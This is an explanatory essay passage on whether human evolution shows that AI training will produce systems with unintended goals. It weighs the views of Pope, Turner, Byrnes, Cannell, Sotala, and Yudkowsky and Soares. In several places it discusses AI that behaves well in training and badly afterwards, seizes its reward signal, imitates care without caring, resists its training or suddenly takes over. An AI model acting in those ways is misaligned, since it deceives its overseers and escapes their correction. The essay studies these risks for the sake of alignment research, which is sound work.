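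It is less clear that those people would want fitness itself. As long as technology stood still, a strong desire to bear and raise children would lead to nearly the same behaviour as a desire to spread one's genes, so selection could not easily favour one over the other, just as it could not easily favour a desire for energy over a taste for sweetness. Because sperm banks would already exist, selection might also produce men who were eager to donate. The desire to raise children and the desire to donate would both be better proxies for fitness than the desires people have now. If technology then started to change again, and parents could lengthen their children's lives by replacing the children's DNA with something else, those who wanted healthy children might well do so.

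Continued selection in the new conditions could therefore make the gap between goals and fitness much smaller. The thought experiment gives much less reason to think that selection would close the gap for conditions that had not yet arisen. How far this applies to AI depends on whether training works like natural selection and whether developers can train a system in the conditions where they will use it.

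### Cannell's case that evolution succeeded

Other critics deny that there was a failure. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that evolution's measure of success is something like the number of copies that genes make of themselves, and that humans are an enormous success by this measure. He puts them more than four orders of magnitude above a typical great ape species. That is about right for chimpanzees, whose population estimates range from about 170,000 to 300,000. The United Nations estimated the human population at 8.2 billion in 2024, which is at least 27,000 people for every chimpanzee.

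Cannell argues that it doesn't matter that few people think about fitness, and that critics who focus on this detail ignore how well the whole design works. A brain runs on about 20 watts and could never calculate how every action affects its genes, so he considers a set of good proxies for fitness the best design available. Each proxy will fail in many individuals, but other proxies make up for it across the population. He adds that some people do seem to want descendants above almost anything else, and that their genes would become more common if the usual desires stopped working.

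He also argues that if evolution often failed to keep intelligent species interested in reproducing, some would have developed technology and then died out. People would by now have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or ancient relatives of elephants, but nobody has.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species on Earth that has ever built cities, so the fossil record can't show what usually happens to species that do. It rules out only a history in which many species reached that stage and then stopped having children. Cannell acknowledges an observation selection effect, since people would not be around to discuss the question if their ancestors had died out. Reliable contraception is also too recent to provide much evidence, because a species that was going to die out from using it would still be numerous sixty years after inventing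 it.

Cannell debated his post the following week with the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre objected to using a species' population size as the score. Within a species, selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. In the model of altruists and selfish organisms, for instance, the selfish type took over while average fitness fell by more than half. Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at the expense of the rest. Such defences exist, but TekhneMakre is right that selection within species was the main force shaping human minds. A species' population size is therefore a poor guide to what selection favoured in its members.

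Cannell's better argument is that for the last 10,000 years or so, people have changed the world mainly to suit their own desires, and their genes have multiplied enormously. If those desires were badly out of line with fitness, he says, the damage should be visible by now. TekhneMakre replied that people wanted technology for their own reasons and that it brought more descendants only as a side effect. Almost any goal is easier to pursue with more food and better tools. To find out what people want, one has to look at what they do when they can get it without having children, and many then have few or none.

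TekhneMakre predicted that humans would eventually do very badly by evolution's measure. Cannell called this circular because it assumes the failure it is supposed to prove. He is right that a forecast is not a historical result. But people's current desires are already a fact, and one can reasonably use them to predict what people will do with more power.

The two disagreed less about AI than one might expect. Cannell's reassurance depends on a large population, in which individual failures average out. He compared an AI that suddenly took over the world to a single medieval person who did so by magic. He gave a 50 to 90% chance that the world this person made would still do reasonably well on fitness, and he described those odds as a high risk of doom. But he considers a sudden takeover unlikely, for other reasons.

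During the debate, TekhneMakre gave up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution in the way an AI could be misaligned with people. Evolution has no preferences about the long-run future that humans could frustrate. The existence proof requires only the remaining claim, which TekhneMakre called "selection-misalignment": a process selects strongly for one thing and creates a planner that pursues another.

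### Whether selection had a target

Sotala doubts that evolution selected for any one thing. He imagines breeding moths and preferring light ones. In his 100 moths, 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light version. He breeds all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each of them contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light version's share rises to 67.5%. The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, while the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

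Sotala says it would be odd to describe him as selecting for fitness, because he selected for light colour and the fitness figures only measure how strongly he did so. By definition, whatever trait a breeder favours has the highest fitness. He thinks natural selection works the same way, except that the favoured traits keep changing. Dark moths became common in England when factories blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air got cleaner. If he is right, people should want the particular things that selection favoured in their ancestors, including children, and most people do. An AI that developers trained consistently for one thing should then be more reliable than humans.

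The commenter who defended foragers' birth rates answered that the moths' colour did not change at random. Dark moths spread because birds ate fewer of them, and light moths returned for the same reason, so selection consistently favoured surviving and reproducing. Similarly, training a program to play Go may reward a tactic only until the program's opponents learn to counter it, but it rewards winning throughout. Sotala thought some bacteria were more like a program that is rewarded first for winning and then for losing. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote do well when few of their rivals are immune, but once all the survivors are immune, those that stop making the toxin do better.

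The commenter has the better case here, because both kinds of bacteria spread by leaving more copies than their rivals. But Sotala's other point still holds. Training can shape a Go program's choices directly around winning, because the program can recognise a win on the board. Evolution could not shape a creature's choices around fitness in this way, because no creature could recognise fitness. For the argument to carry over to AI, its defenders need to show that training leaves a similar gap between what is selected for and what the system can recognise.

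The exchange led Sotala to separate two versions of the argument. In the weak version, a behaviour that served some purpose in one environment will continue in another even if it no longer serves that purpose, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Sotala accepts this. In the strong version, humans now do things completely divorced from what selection favoured, so an AI's behaviour will change almost beyond recognition. He rejects this version because most people still want children and most of the other things their ancestors wanted. The commenter thought the weak version was enough to support the fear of a sharp left turn. The weak version does show that one could happen, but not how far an AI's behaviour would depart from what its developers wanted.

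### What people would give up for their genes

A year earlier, Soares had used a series of hypothetical offers to try to settle whether people are motivated by genetic fitness. In one, someone would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that is better at finding you safe places with plenty of food. If this made you less attractive to mates, they would adjust your looks to compensate. A creature that cared only about fitness would accept at once. In another offer, your children could move to bodies without genomes. Most parents would presumably still love them, although nearly everything that matters for fitness would be lost. In the most extreme offer, someone would kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible.

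These offers test motives that no historical record could reveal, since nobody has ever faced such a choice. But they rely on introspection, and people may refuse partly because they wouldn't trust whoever was offering. Distrust seems unlikely to be the main reason people would turn down the last offer, though. *A lot of people want kids*, another page of the book's supplement, adds that people have so far accepted every technology that gave them more of what they like, such as sex without reproduction, and predicts that they would also trade their genomes for longer, healthier lives if they could.

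Soares distinguishes this claim about humans from his more controversial belief that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be very good. He reasons that two goals that lead to similar actions under ordinary conditions tend to lead to very different ones when pursued to extremes. That is plausible, but the offers show only that people's goals could diverge from fitness. It would take a further argument to show that an AI would have the power and the inclination to pursue its goals to such extremes.

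He also answers the objection that evolution can't want anything and so can't be disappointed. He agrees but doesn't find this reassuring, because people wouldn't obey evolution even if it could object, and an AI might likewise decide that human wishes were too incoherent to count, or not care about them either way.

### How the verdict changes with the measure

Even specialists have no single standard for evolutionary success. *Evolutionary Success* (2023), a scholarly chapter, asks whether a complex species counts as successful if its complexity makes it prone to extinction. Whether humans count as successful also depends on the standard used.

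In terms of population, Cannell is clearly right so far. There were perhaps five million people when farming began, and there are more than a thousand times as many today. Growth was fastest after 1950. In that year there were about 2.5 billion people, and women had nearly five children each on average. By 2024 the average had fallen to 2.25, yet the population had more than tripled, because more children survived, adults lived longer, and the large generations born earlier had children of their own.

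Human reproductive success therefore looks worse when measured by births per woman than by the number of people alive. The United Nations reports that more than half of all countries are already below 2.1 births per woman, roughly the rate that keeps a population steady where few children die. But births are misleading over long periods. The population barely grew for most of prehistory, so on average only about two of each woman's children can have lived to have children themselves, however many she bore. Women today have about as many surviving children as their distant ancestors did.

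Humans could have far more surviving children than they do. In the mid-twentieth century the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that rejected contraception, averaged about ten children per woman, and nearly all of them survived. The current world average is less than a quarter of that. People who accuse humanity of failing evolution usually mean this shortfall. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* describes the argument that people who cared about spreading their genes would use their present wealth to raise families of fifty. So humans do very well compared with other apes, about as well per woman as their own ancestors, and badly compared with what they could achieve.

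The verdict on humans could also differ depending on whether they are judged in 1960, 2024 or 2300, even if what people fundamentally want stays the same. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and the average number of births per woman to fall to about 1.8 by 2100. If it stayed there, each generation would be about 14% smaller than the one before, and ten billion people would become about two billion after ten generations, or some three centuries. That would still be thousands of times the number of chimpanzees. A commenter on Cannell's post argued that the population would never fall that far, because groups that want more children, such as the Amish, would make up a growing share of humanity. Another commenter doubted this, because birth rates have tended to fall in every kind of society as it gets richer, and cultures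 can change much faster than genes.

Motives are harder to measure. Sotala cites a survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them, so most people have children or want some. But wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. Sperm banks could let men have hundreds of children at almost no cost, yet most men don't donate. Cannell points to exceptions, including a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm. He also mentions Elon Musk, who has many children, but TekhneMakre asked how many more Musk could have had by donating sperm.

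In a note to another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares report an informal poll that asked whether people would pay one dollar to have a million children born the following year each carry one of their chromosomes, with the parents' agreement. They equate this to having about 21,700 children, since people have 46 chromosomes, but a child inherits only 23 from each parent, so the correct figure is nearly 43,500. About 51% of more than 1,500 respondents accepted. When the price was $10,000, far less than it usually costs to raise one child, only 30% did. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the result too seriously, because the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing". Some may also have accepted because they thought their genes would make the children healthier.

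## Whether natural selection resembles the training of neural networks

Human goals differ from fitness, whether or not one calls that a failure, but this is a reason to worry about AI only if training shares whatever caused the difference. Training resembles natural selection in that natural selection changes genomes, which build the brains that control what people do, and gradient descent changes the weights that control what a network does. But a brain goes on learning for decades after birth, while a network's weights usually stay fixed once its developers release it. It is therefore unclear whether training corresponds more closely to natural selection or to the learning a person does during life.

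### Rival ways to match evolution with training

Three answers are common, and they differ on where a gap between intended and acquired goals could open. (The "architecture" in the table is the plan of a network's parts and connections, which researchers choose before training sets the weights.)

| Match | Evolution corresponds to | A human life corresponds to | Where a gap could open |
|---|---|---|---|
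| Evolution as gradient descent | Training | Use of the finished system | Between the training criterion and the system's goals |
| Evolution as the researchers' choices | The choice of architecture and reward | Training | Between what researchers want and what they reward, or between the reward and what the system learns to pursue |
| No useful counterpart | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps in any of these places, but evolution is no evidence about it |

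Hubinger and colleagues compare gradient descent to evolution, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. Turner and Pope think it is better to compare training to a human life. So does Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn.

Part of this disagreement is about how much of the human mind the genome specifies. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) raised the comparison on the forum LessWrong, and Byrnes replied that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He contrasted this with the views of Pinker and of Cosmides and Tooby, who give such learning a smaller role, and thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to their view. If the genome specifies most of what people want, an adult resembles a finished product of evolution, but if it specifies only some basic drives and a way to learn, childhood looks much more like training.

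### Pope's explanation of the human leap

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities rose sharply for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In a species without culture, the brains of each generation together make many billions of small updates as the animals learn throughout their lives. When the animals die, everything they learned is lost, and the next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes.

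Humans changed one step in this cycle when they began to teach their children some of what they had learned. Pope gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. Nobody knows how to compare a brain update with a generation of selection, so the number is only an illustration. But even if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

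On this account, ancestral brains improved smoothly, but the improvement had little effect until people could accumulate what they learned. Then a huge capacity for learning, which every earlier generation had wasted, suddenly became useful.

AI developers don't waste learning on anything like this scale. To copy evolution, they would have to train millions of small networks from scratch, delete them all, change the design slightly and start again. Instead they put most of their computing power into one large network. OpenAI predicted some aspects of the performance of GPT-4, its 2023 language model, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the work of tuning GPT-4's design used as much computing power as the final training run.

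Developers usually train each new model from scratch, without what earlier models learned, which is a little like losing a generation's learning when it dies. But each leading model uses much more computing power than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all of a model's predecessors together used only about a ninth as much as it does (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). Carrying over everything they had learned would therefore save about 11% of the computation, far too little to produce a leap like the human one.

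Pope compares evolution to a carmaker run by insane space clowns, whose cars sometimes explode because the clowns fit them with landmines. Other carmakers have to prevent fires too, but they can't learn how from the clowns' crashes. To repeat the human leap by the same route, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective leaves out human values, put billions of times more optimization into its learning than into building it, and never intervene as it learned. Pope thinks this would be a terrible way to make AI even for someone who cared only about its abilities. One experimental method did put 10 to 40 times more computing power into an inner learning process than into the outer one, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner part.

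A commenter objected that humans have made at least two leaps. Passing on knowledge may explain the first, when people began to behave in modern ways, but it leaves open why their abilities leapt again once enough such people were together. Pope could answer that large, connected populations keep more of what they learn, and that writing and printing help them keep still more, which fits Henrich's work on collective brains. But that answer also means that the bottleneck on passing on knowledge opened in stages, so Pope can't assume that AI has already passed the last one.

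AI systems may have a bottleneck of their own. A chatbot that works out how to fix an unusual fault usually keeps nothing from the conversation unless somebody saves it. If developers found a reliable way to merge what millions of copies learn in use, progress could speed up noticeably. But developers probably don't use a billion times more computing power to run models than to train them, so this leap should be much smaller than the human one.

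### What Pope's argument leaves standing

Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly. AI systems might do AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contributed more than people. They might also gather their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and thinks researchers can study early versions of both. He considers self-gathered data the riskier of the two because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture, and repeated training on its own output could move it away from human values.

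An argument about speed also doesn't show that a system will learn the right goals. In the maze with red doors, a network could improve very gradually and still learn to seek red things.

Pope has a separate argument about goals, which he made earlier in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). Each modern person's brain starts learning from scratch in modern conditions, so Pope treats ancient and modern humans as two training runs on different data. People often describe humans instead as "trained" in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" in the modern one. In his view, the differences between ancient and modern humans are unsurprising and don't show what happens when one trained system moves to a new environment.

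This is a good criticism of the usual wording, but people sometimes move to a new environment after they have learned most of their habits. Migrants from poor countries to rich ones tend to gain weight, for example, though they formed many of their tastes before leaving. Pope could reply that their brains are still learning, so their training never stopped. That is fair, but it makes humans a less reassuring model for any AI that also keeps learning after deployment.

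Pope concludes that evolution should not affect our forecasts if we understand the mechanism behind the human case and know that it is absent from AI development. That follows, but few people can be certain of both conditions. Someone might be 80% sure of them and otherwise give evolution a relevance weight of 0.5. If they start out treating all rates of unintended goals as equally likely and have already ruled out zero, evolution raises their expected rate from 0.50 to 0.52, so they can disagree with Pope in principle and still make nearly the same forecast.

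His confidence that AI will keep its intended goals is based mainly on evidence from AI itself. He lists eight techniques for shaping the behaviour of AI systems and eleven recent technical advances, such as better optimizers, and doesn't expect any of the advances to badly disrupt any of the techniques. He also recommends testing the techniques in combination with the advances. Developers would learn more about their next model from such tests than from evolution. But the advances he lists mostly make training cheaper or more efficient, so even if the techniques work alongside them, that wouldn't show that the techniques will still work on a system that understands its training and has a reason to resist it.

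### Byrnes on who designs the learner

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares training to learning within a human lifetime rather than to evolution. In his example, engineers write code that trains a program to play Pac-Man. Their code corresponds to the human genome, the training to a lifetime of learning, and the trained program to an adult. Nothing corresponds to evolution, because the engineers designed the code themselves.

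According to Byrnes, evolution would be a good model of AI development only if three things were all true. An automated search would have to find the AI's algorithm. The search, not the programmers, would have to do most of the design work. And the algorithm would have to think and learn without more help from the search, as people can work out the answer to a hard question without evolving further.

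Byrnes doubts that all three will be true, because people invented every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks automated search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on a few general principles, but they can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. If an AI needed a month to learn about the world from nothing, a search that restarted it after every change could make only 120 changes in ten years. The programmers would surely start improving the algorithm themselves instead of waiting.

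He thought the evolution analogy might work for a network that finishes training with a great deal of knowledge and can keep learning without further changes to its weights. In 2021 he considered such a network unlikely, because one that already knows a textbook's contents earns little extra reward for learning to read it, so training may not teach it to learn. Developers would also have to solve the central problem of AI twice, once in the training method and again inside the network.

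Language models have since moved some way in this direction. A model with fixed weights can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, or the structure of a large program, from its input and then reason about it at length. For a model like this, training resembles evolution and a long task resembles a human life. If developers keep updating the weights as the system works, training resembles a human life more closely, so the right comparison depends partly on what they build.

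In January 2025, Byrnes returned to the subject in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, which reviews arguments that capabilities generalize further than alignment and arguments that alignment generalizes further. Yudkowsky had argued that experience corrects beliefs but not goals. Byrnes adds that people can also improve their beliefs without a teacher, by checking whether an idea fits what else they know.

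Byrnes still considered evolution a poor analogy, and proposed a story in its place. A demigod called Ev wants creatures that will spread their genes, so she designs humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful way to learn and some sensible drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them, adjusts the design and leaves them alone. When she returns, they are drinking cola, exploring video-game worlds from their sofas and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

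The story avoids Byrnes's main objection to the evolution analogy because Ev is an intelligent designer who chose every drive herself. Her humans still surprise her, because she chose their drives for life on the savannah and they went on to invent a different world. But AI developers can check their systems far more often than Ev did, so her experience is most relevant to AIs left to act and invent things on their own.

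### Whether ice cream is a training failure

Ice cream has become the standard example in this dispute. Ancestral humans never ate anything like this cold mixture of sugar and fat. Soares points out that people have many particular tastes, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted, rather than wanting whatever food they believe will spread their genes. He takes this as a sign of how odd a mind's goals can be when it was selected for something else.

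Pope thinks learning worked normally here. A child eats ice cream, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and the child becomes more likely to eat it again. Anyone who watched which actions brought reward could have predicted the result. In most of the AI scenarios people fear, by contrast, the system behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards. If an AI came to want something bad the way children come to want ice cream, it would already have done the bad thing in training and been rewarded for it. Pope's remedy is to avoid rewarding bad actions, though he doesn't claim this is easy.

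His critics reply that this remedy assumes a solution to the original problem, because somebody has to recognize that the action is bad before withholding the reward. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that evolution could hardly build in such a judgement, because early brains had no concept like "nutrition" to connect to the reward system. Developers understand the concepts they care about, but they can't inspect every action during training, so they often use a second network to predict what people would approve of, and its predictions may be wrong.

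Much of the dispute is about what to call the training criterion. Selection never favoured eating ice cream as such, whichever criterion is used, but the choice determines which kind of alignment failed. If the criterion is fitness, a taste for ice cream is a failure of inner alignment, because people's goals don't match what selection favoured. If it is the brain's reward, inner alignment succeeded, because people learned to want what the reward reinforced, but outer alignment failed, because the reward was a poor stand-in for fitness.

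The choice of description matters more for the remedy. Pope's is more hopeful because developers can change what they reward. It also fits the ice cream example well, since no child craves ice cream before tasting it. But the liking for sweetness is innate, so evolution still plays a part.

Better rewards would not prevent every mistake, because people also learn to value things that accompanied a reward. Suppose a family sits round the fire whenever it rains, and the children enjoy the warmth and company. One of them may grow up to love rainy days, even when spending them alone in a cold flat. The child's reward circuitry responded to the right things, warmth and company, but the child also learned to value rain. If training resembles a human life, then, goals can go wrong both in what is rewarded and in what is learned from the rewards.

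### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares know that gradient descent differs from evolution. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the two have much in common because both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior." The book concludes that developers play the role of natural selection, not that of an engineer who designs each part for a purpose.

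The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, also admits that the processes differ, but says the differences don't affect the lesson he draws. He says he keeps bringing up human evolution because it is the only example of an outer optimization loop that produced a general intelligence.

He is right if his lesson is only that good behaviour in training doesn't prove good goals, because both processes score behaviour instead of goals. The stronger lesson, that bad goals are likely, is harder to defend. One cause of the gap between human goals and fitness was that early animals had no concept of fitness, whereas a language model can have a good concept of what its developers want. But two goals can still earn the same score, as in the maze. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of helping people and getting people to say that they have been helped.

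Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the differences between the processes make human-like values less likely in AIs. Current AIs, for example, learn from imitating human text and solving artificial problems, whereas human ancestors had to find mates and allies in small groups. They think raising AIs in a simulated tribe wouldn't solve the problem, because biologists don't know exactly which features of ancestral life mattered. They doubt that even evolution would produce the same values if it ran again from around the jellyfish stage.

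Natural selection also has less room to store information than gradient descent does. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits. That comes to about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, which is too little to hold complete instructions for deceiving other people in every situation. Humans needed to look like good friends, and genes that made them really care about their friends were a simple shortcut. Gradient descent doesn't need this shortcut, because it adjusts every parameter directly and has room for a vast number of conversational patterns.

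*Human Values Are Contingent*, also in the supplement, describes a related shortcut. Human ancestors could predict one another by using their own brains as a model, because their brains worked in much the same way. The authors guess that this is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. An AI has no toes or pain nerves, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. It could make excellent predictions without sharing the feeling, much as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

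These are reasons to doubt that AIs will become kind in the way people did, but they don't show that AIs can't become kind in some other way. In the supplement's example, a robot arm works without blood because engineers found another way to move it. Gradient descent might likewise produce concern for people in another way, though a task that only requires an AI to predict people doesn't obviously favour this.

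### Who gains from the differences

The optimists' best argument is that developers control the data and the reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, compares AI developers to dog breeders, who choose which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Wild ancestors never had to meet a breeder's standards. Human children can't choose what their own brains find rewarding, which can include cruelty and cheating, but AI developers can choose not to reward either.

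Control is useful only if people know what to select for and want the right thing. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* admits that chatbots sometimes encourage users' delusions because companies also train them to be enjoyable to talk to. A friendly dog also might not be safe if it had much more power. In the essay's example, superintelligent dogs replace humanity with owners who love and play with them more than people ever could.

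More frequent correction also helps developers. Natural selection acts only through reproduction and doesn't correct an organism that learns the wrong lesson. Gradient descent adjusts every weight after each batch of examples, and developers can pause to test the system and change its training. But corrections can remove only the mistakes that affect the score. In the maze where every door is red, even a million corrections wouldn't teach a network to prefer doors to red things. Adding a single maze with a blue door could do more, if somebody thought to include it. Developers also lose much of this advantage once an AI is working without supervision.

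Both sides can use information capacity to support their case. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the size of the human genome, though the model hasn't necessarily learned a thousand times as much. Byrnes made a similar correction after comparing the genome with the brain's more than 100 trillion synapses, because the number of synapses doesn't measure how much information they store. Still, a large model clearly has room for ideas that a genome could never specify.

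An optimist can point out that no dog's genome contains the idea of an ideal companion, while a language model can describe one in detail and may learn to act on the description. A pessimist can answer that a model with enough capacity to do this could also store thousands of ways to sound caring without caring. A person rating conversations would give both kinds of model high scores. Which kind training produces depends on which is easier for gradient descent to reach, and on whether the training examples include situations in which a caring system and a convincing imitation would behave differently.

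## The view that humans show learned minds can come to care

Training may not distinguish a system that cares from one that imitates caring, but human childhood reliably produces people who care about their families, and many of them also care about strangers and animals. A newborn doesn't know who its family are, yet a few years later the child will be upset to hear that its brother is ill. People learn these values after birth, with the help of fairly simple reward circuitry, so at least one learning process produces care for real things in the world. Turner and Pope think AI researchers should study this precedent before any other.

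If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, just as a pigeon proves that flight is possible. The argument compares AI training with a human life, as Pope also does elsewhere, so evolution's failure to make people want genetic fitness doesn't refute it. Few people deny that humans care about one another, but they disagree about how much of this caring is learned, how simple the circuitry is, and whether AI training could do anything similar.

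### Starting from minds that exist

Researchers who want to give an AI a goal sometimes practise on a simple one, such as making diamonds. Some of them started from AIXI, a purely mathematical model of an ideal reasoner, and asked how it could still recognise a diamond if its theory of physics changed. Turner once thought this was a good way to begin, but he now recommends first asking how people come to care about diamonds, a habit he learned from Pope. Some people do care about them, so there must be a complete causal explanation of how that happened, while there may be none for AIXI.

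Turner imagines aliens who visit Earth and describe computers made of protein, some of which share human values. Alignment researchers would surely want to know how the aliens had achieved this, even if the method was hard to understand and might not work for more intelligent computers. He points out that human brains are computers of this kind, and that researchers can study them now.

Dogs are a better example than diamonds, because, as one reader objected, people want diamonds as a symbol of wealth, which clever marketing made them, and not for their chemistry. Suppose one button would make your dog miserable but convince you that it was happy, and another would make it happy but convince you that it was miserable. Most owners would presumably press the second, so they care about the dog and not their own pleasant belief. This bears on the common fear that an AI system will learn to want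 its reward signal and seize control of it. Drug addiction shows that people sometimes do pursue the signal, but most parents would refuse a lifetime of bliss if it meant losing a child.

Turner wants to find the mechanism by which learning produces care in people, and then judge how far it extends. He doesn't claim that the human case alone shows learning will produce care in a slightly superhuman machine. Pope gives the example of flight, where no bird can lift a ton but the aerodynamic principles that keep birds up also work for cargo planes. Critics had suggested that people treat each other well mainly because they have roughly equal power, which people and a superintelligence would not have. Pope replied that nobody can know whether a mechanism will scale until they know what it is. By the same reasoning, nobody can yet be confident that this one will.

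### What genes can and cannot specify

Turner argues that a detailed genetic plan for loving one's brother couldn't work. The concept of one's brother forms in the cortex, which he thinks starts out more or less random, so the cells that represent the brother will differ from person to person. A circuit laid down before birth can't connect to cells whose location can't be predicted. This matters for AI developers because they would have little to learn from childhood if it only carried out a genetic plan.

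AI developers have the same difficulty. Before training a network, they can't write a program that will later find the network's concept of a tree and count the trees the network believes exist. Genes can specify reactions to what comes directly from the senses, because the nerves from the eye, for example, are in predictable places. An innate circuit might detect the rough pattern of a cute face and trigger a reward. But on Turner's account, no innate circuit could detect that a person is thinking about their family, or about cheating on a partner.

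Perhaps the concept of a person always forms in roughly the same part of the brain, and genes specify a connection to that part. Turner answers that people born blind use much of the cortex differently and still love their families. Alternatively, genes could encode a few crude examples and later strengthen the connection to whichever cells respond to them most. In 2022 Turner put the chance that genes reach several concepts of this sort at under 4%, then at 8% and then at 3%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024 because researchers had developed gradient routing, a way to control which parts of a network learn from which examples. Something similar might happen in the brain, though he said it wasn't clear that it does.

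The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has objected that values are partly heritable. That doesn't show that genes contain the values, since mathematical ability is also heritable and genes don't contain algebra. Genes might instead affect how strongly a child reacts to other people's distress, and so what the child learns to care about. But if small inherited differences in the circuitry behind such reactions change what people end up valuing, a rough copy of that circuitry in a machine might not be good enough.

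Turner thinks the biology is encouraging for AI unless genes access learned concepts by some means that developers can't copy. If genes access them by a means developers can copy, there is a method to discover. If genes don't access them at all, crude rewards are enough to produce love of family.

### How a brain could turn rewards into concern

Byrnes has proposed a much more detailed mechanism. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in 2024, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge, and a Steering Subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate reactions and supplies rewards. The puzzle is how the Steering Subsystem, which has no concept of a friend or an insult, can respond when a friend is insulted.

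Fear of spiders is a simpler case. An innate detector responds to a small skittering shape and makes a person jumpy. Another part of the brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany this reaction, and soon the words "there's a spider behind you" can trigger it with no spider in view. Byrnes thinks that people also have crude innate detectors for human faces, voices and movements, and that through the same kind of learning, just thinking of a person comes to trigger the reactions these detectors produce.

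Next, the brain has to register what the other person feels. Everyone learns from experience which of their thoughts go with being stressed or pleased. Byrnes suggests that when a colleague walks in looking harassed, the observer's brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. If the idea of stress is active at that moment, the colleague caused it. The Steering Subsystem then has one signal that stress is present and another that the thought is about somebody else.

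The observer's reaction then depends on whether they regard the colleague as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and a friend's distress is unpleasant, so the observer learns to want friends to be well. For enemies the reactions are reversed, and the same circuit produces spite. According to Byrnes, the circuit also makes people want approval, because it responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact. At that moment the other person is usually thinking about the observer, who therefore learns to want that person to be pleased with the observer.

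Byrnes regards the division of the brain and the spider mechanism as solid, but he calls his examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best." If he is right, the reward circuitry behind kindness may be small, but it includes machinery specifically for noticing other people and reacting to their feelings. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he adds that desires fade if they stop predicting reward. A learner without this machinery might pick up some concern for others by chance, but would lose it as it kept learning. He thinks sociopaths mostly have very weak versions of these social rewards, and they grow up among other people and learn a great deal about them without coming to care. His account supports Turner and Pope's claim that a mechanism exists, but it gives little reason to think that an AI will come to care if nobody builds the mechanism in.

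An exact copy of the circuit would not make an AI safe either. The easiest way to stop feeling bad about a friend's suffering is to look away from it, and people also persuade themselves that the sufferer is unimportant, hostile or really doing fine. Byrnes says the puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. Sympathy alone also gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink. He thinks people mostly don't because they also want others to think well of them. An AI that had only the sympathy might do it.

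### Building the same instincts into a machine

In 2022 the researcher Cameron Berg proposed that engineers should work out the algorithms behind human concern for others and build an improved version into AI. He noticed that many safety plans rely on a person at some crucial point. In one, two AIs debate and a human judge decides which argued honestly. People who like such plans wouldn't want a psychopath as the judge, so they must be trusting some feature of how most human minds work, and Berg wants to build that feature into the AI itself.

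An obvious worry is that people are also jealous, short-sighted and obsessed with status. Berg would leave some of these traits out of a machine, but he doubts that the good and bad ones can be fully separated, since someone who loves their neighbour may also hate whoever kills that neighbour. His better answer is that people can see these faults and try to correct them. A machine that inherited this habit of self-criticism might improve on the traits it was given.

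Berg also argues that greater intelligence shouldn't spoil good values, because cleverer people are on average no less helpful than others. Readers pointed out that people differ so little in intelligence that this is weak evidence about a superintelligence. They were more worried about power, since most human kindness developed among people who could retaliate. How well kindness survives when others can't retaliate is an empirical question about human behaviour, and it affects Berg's plan more than the IQ figures do.

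### Whether kindness was an accident

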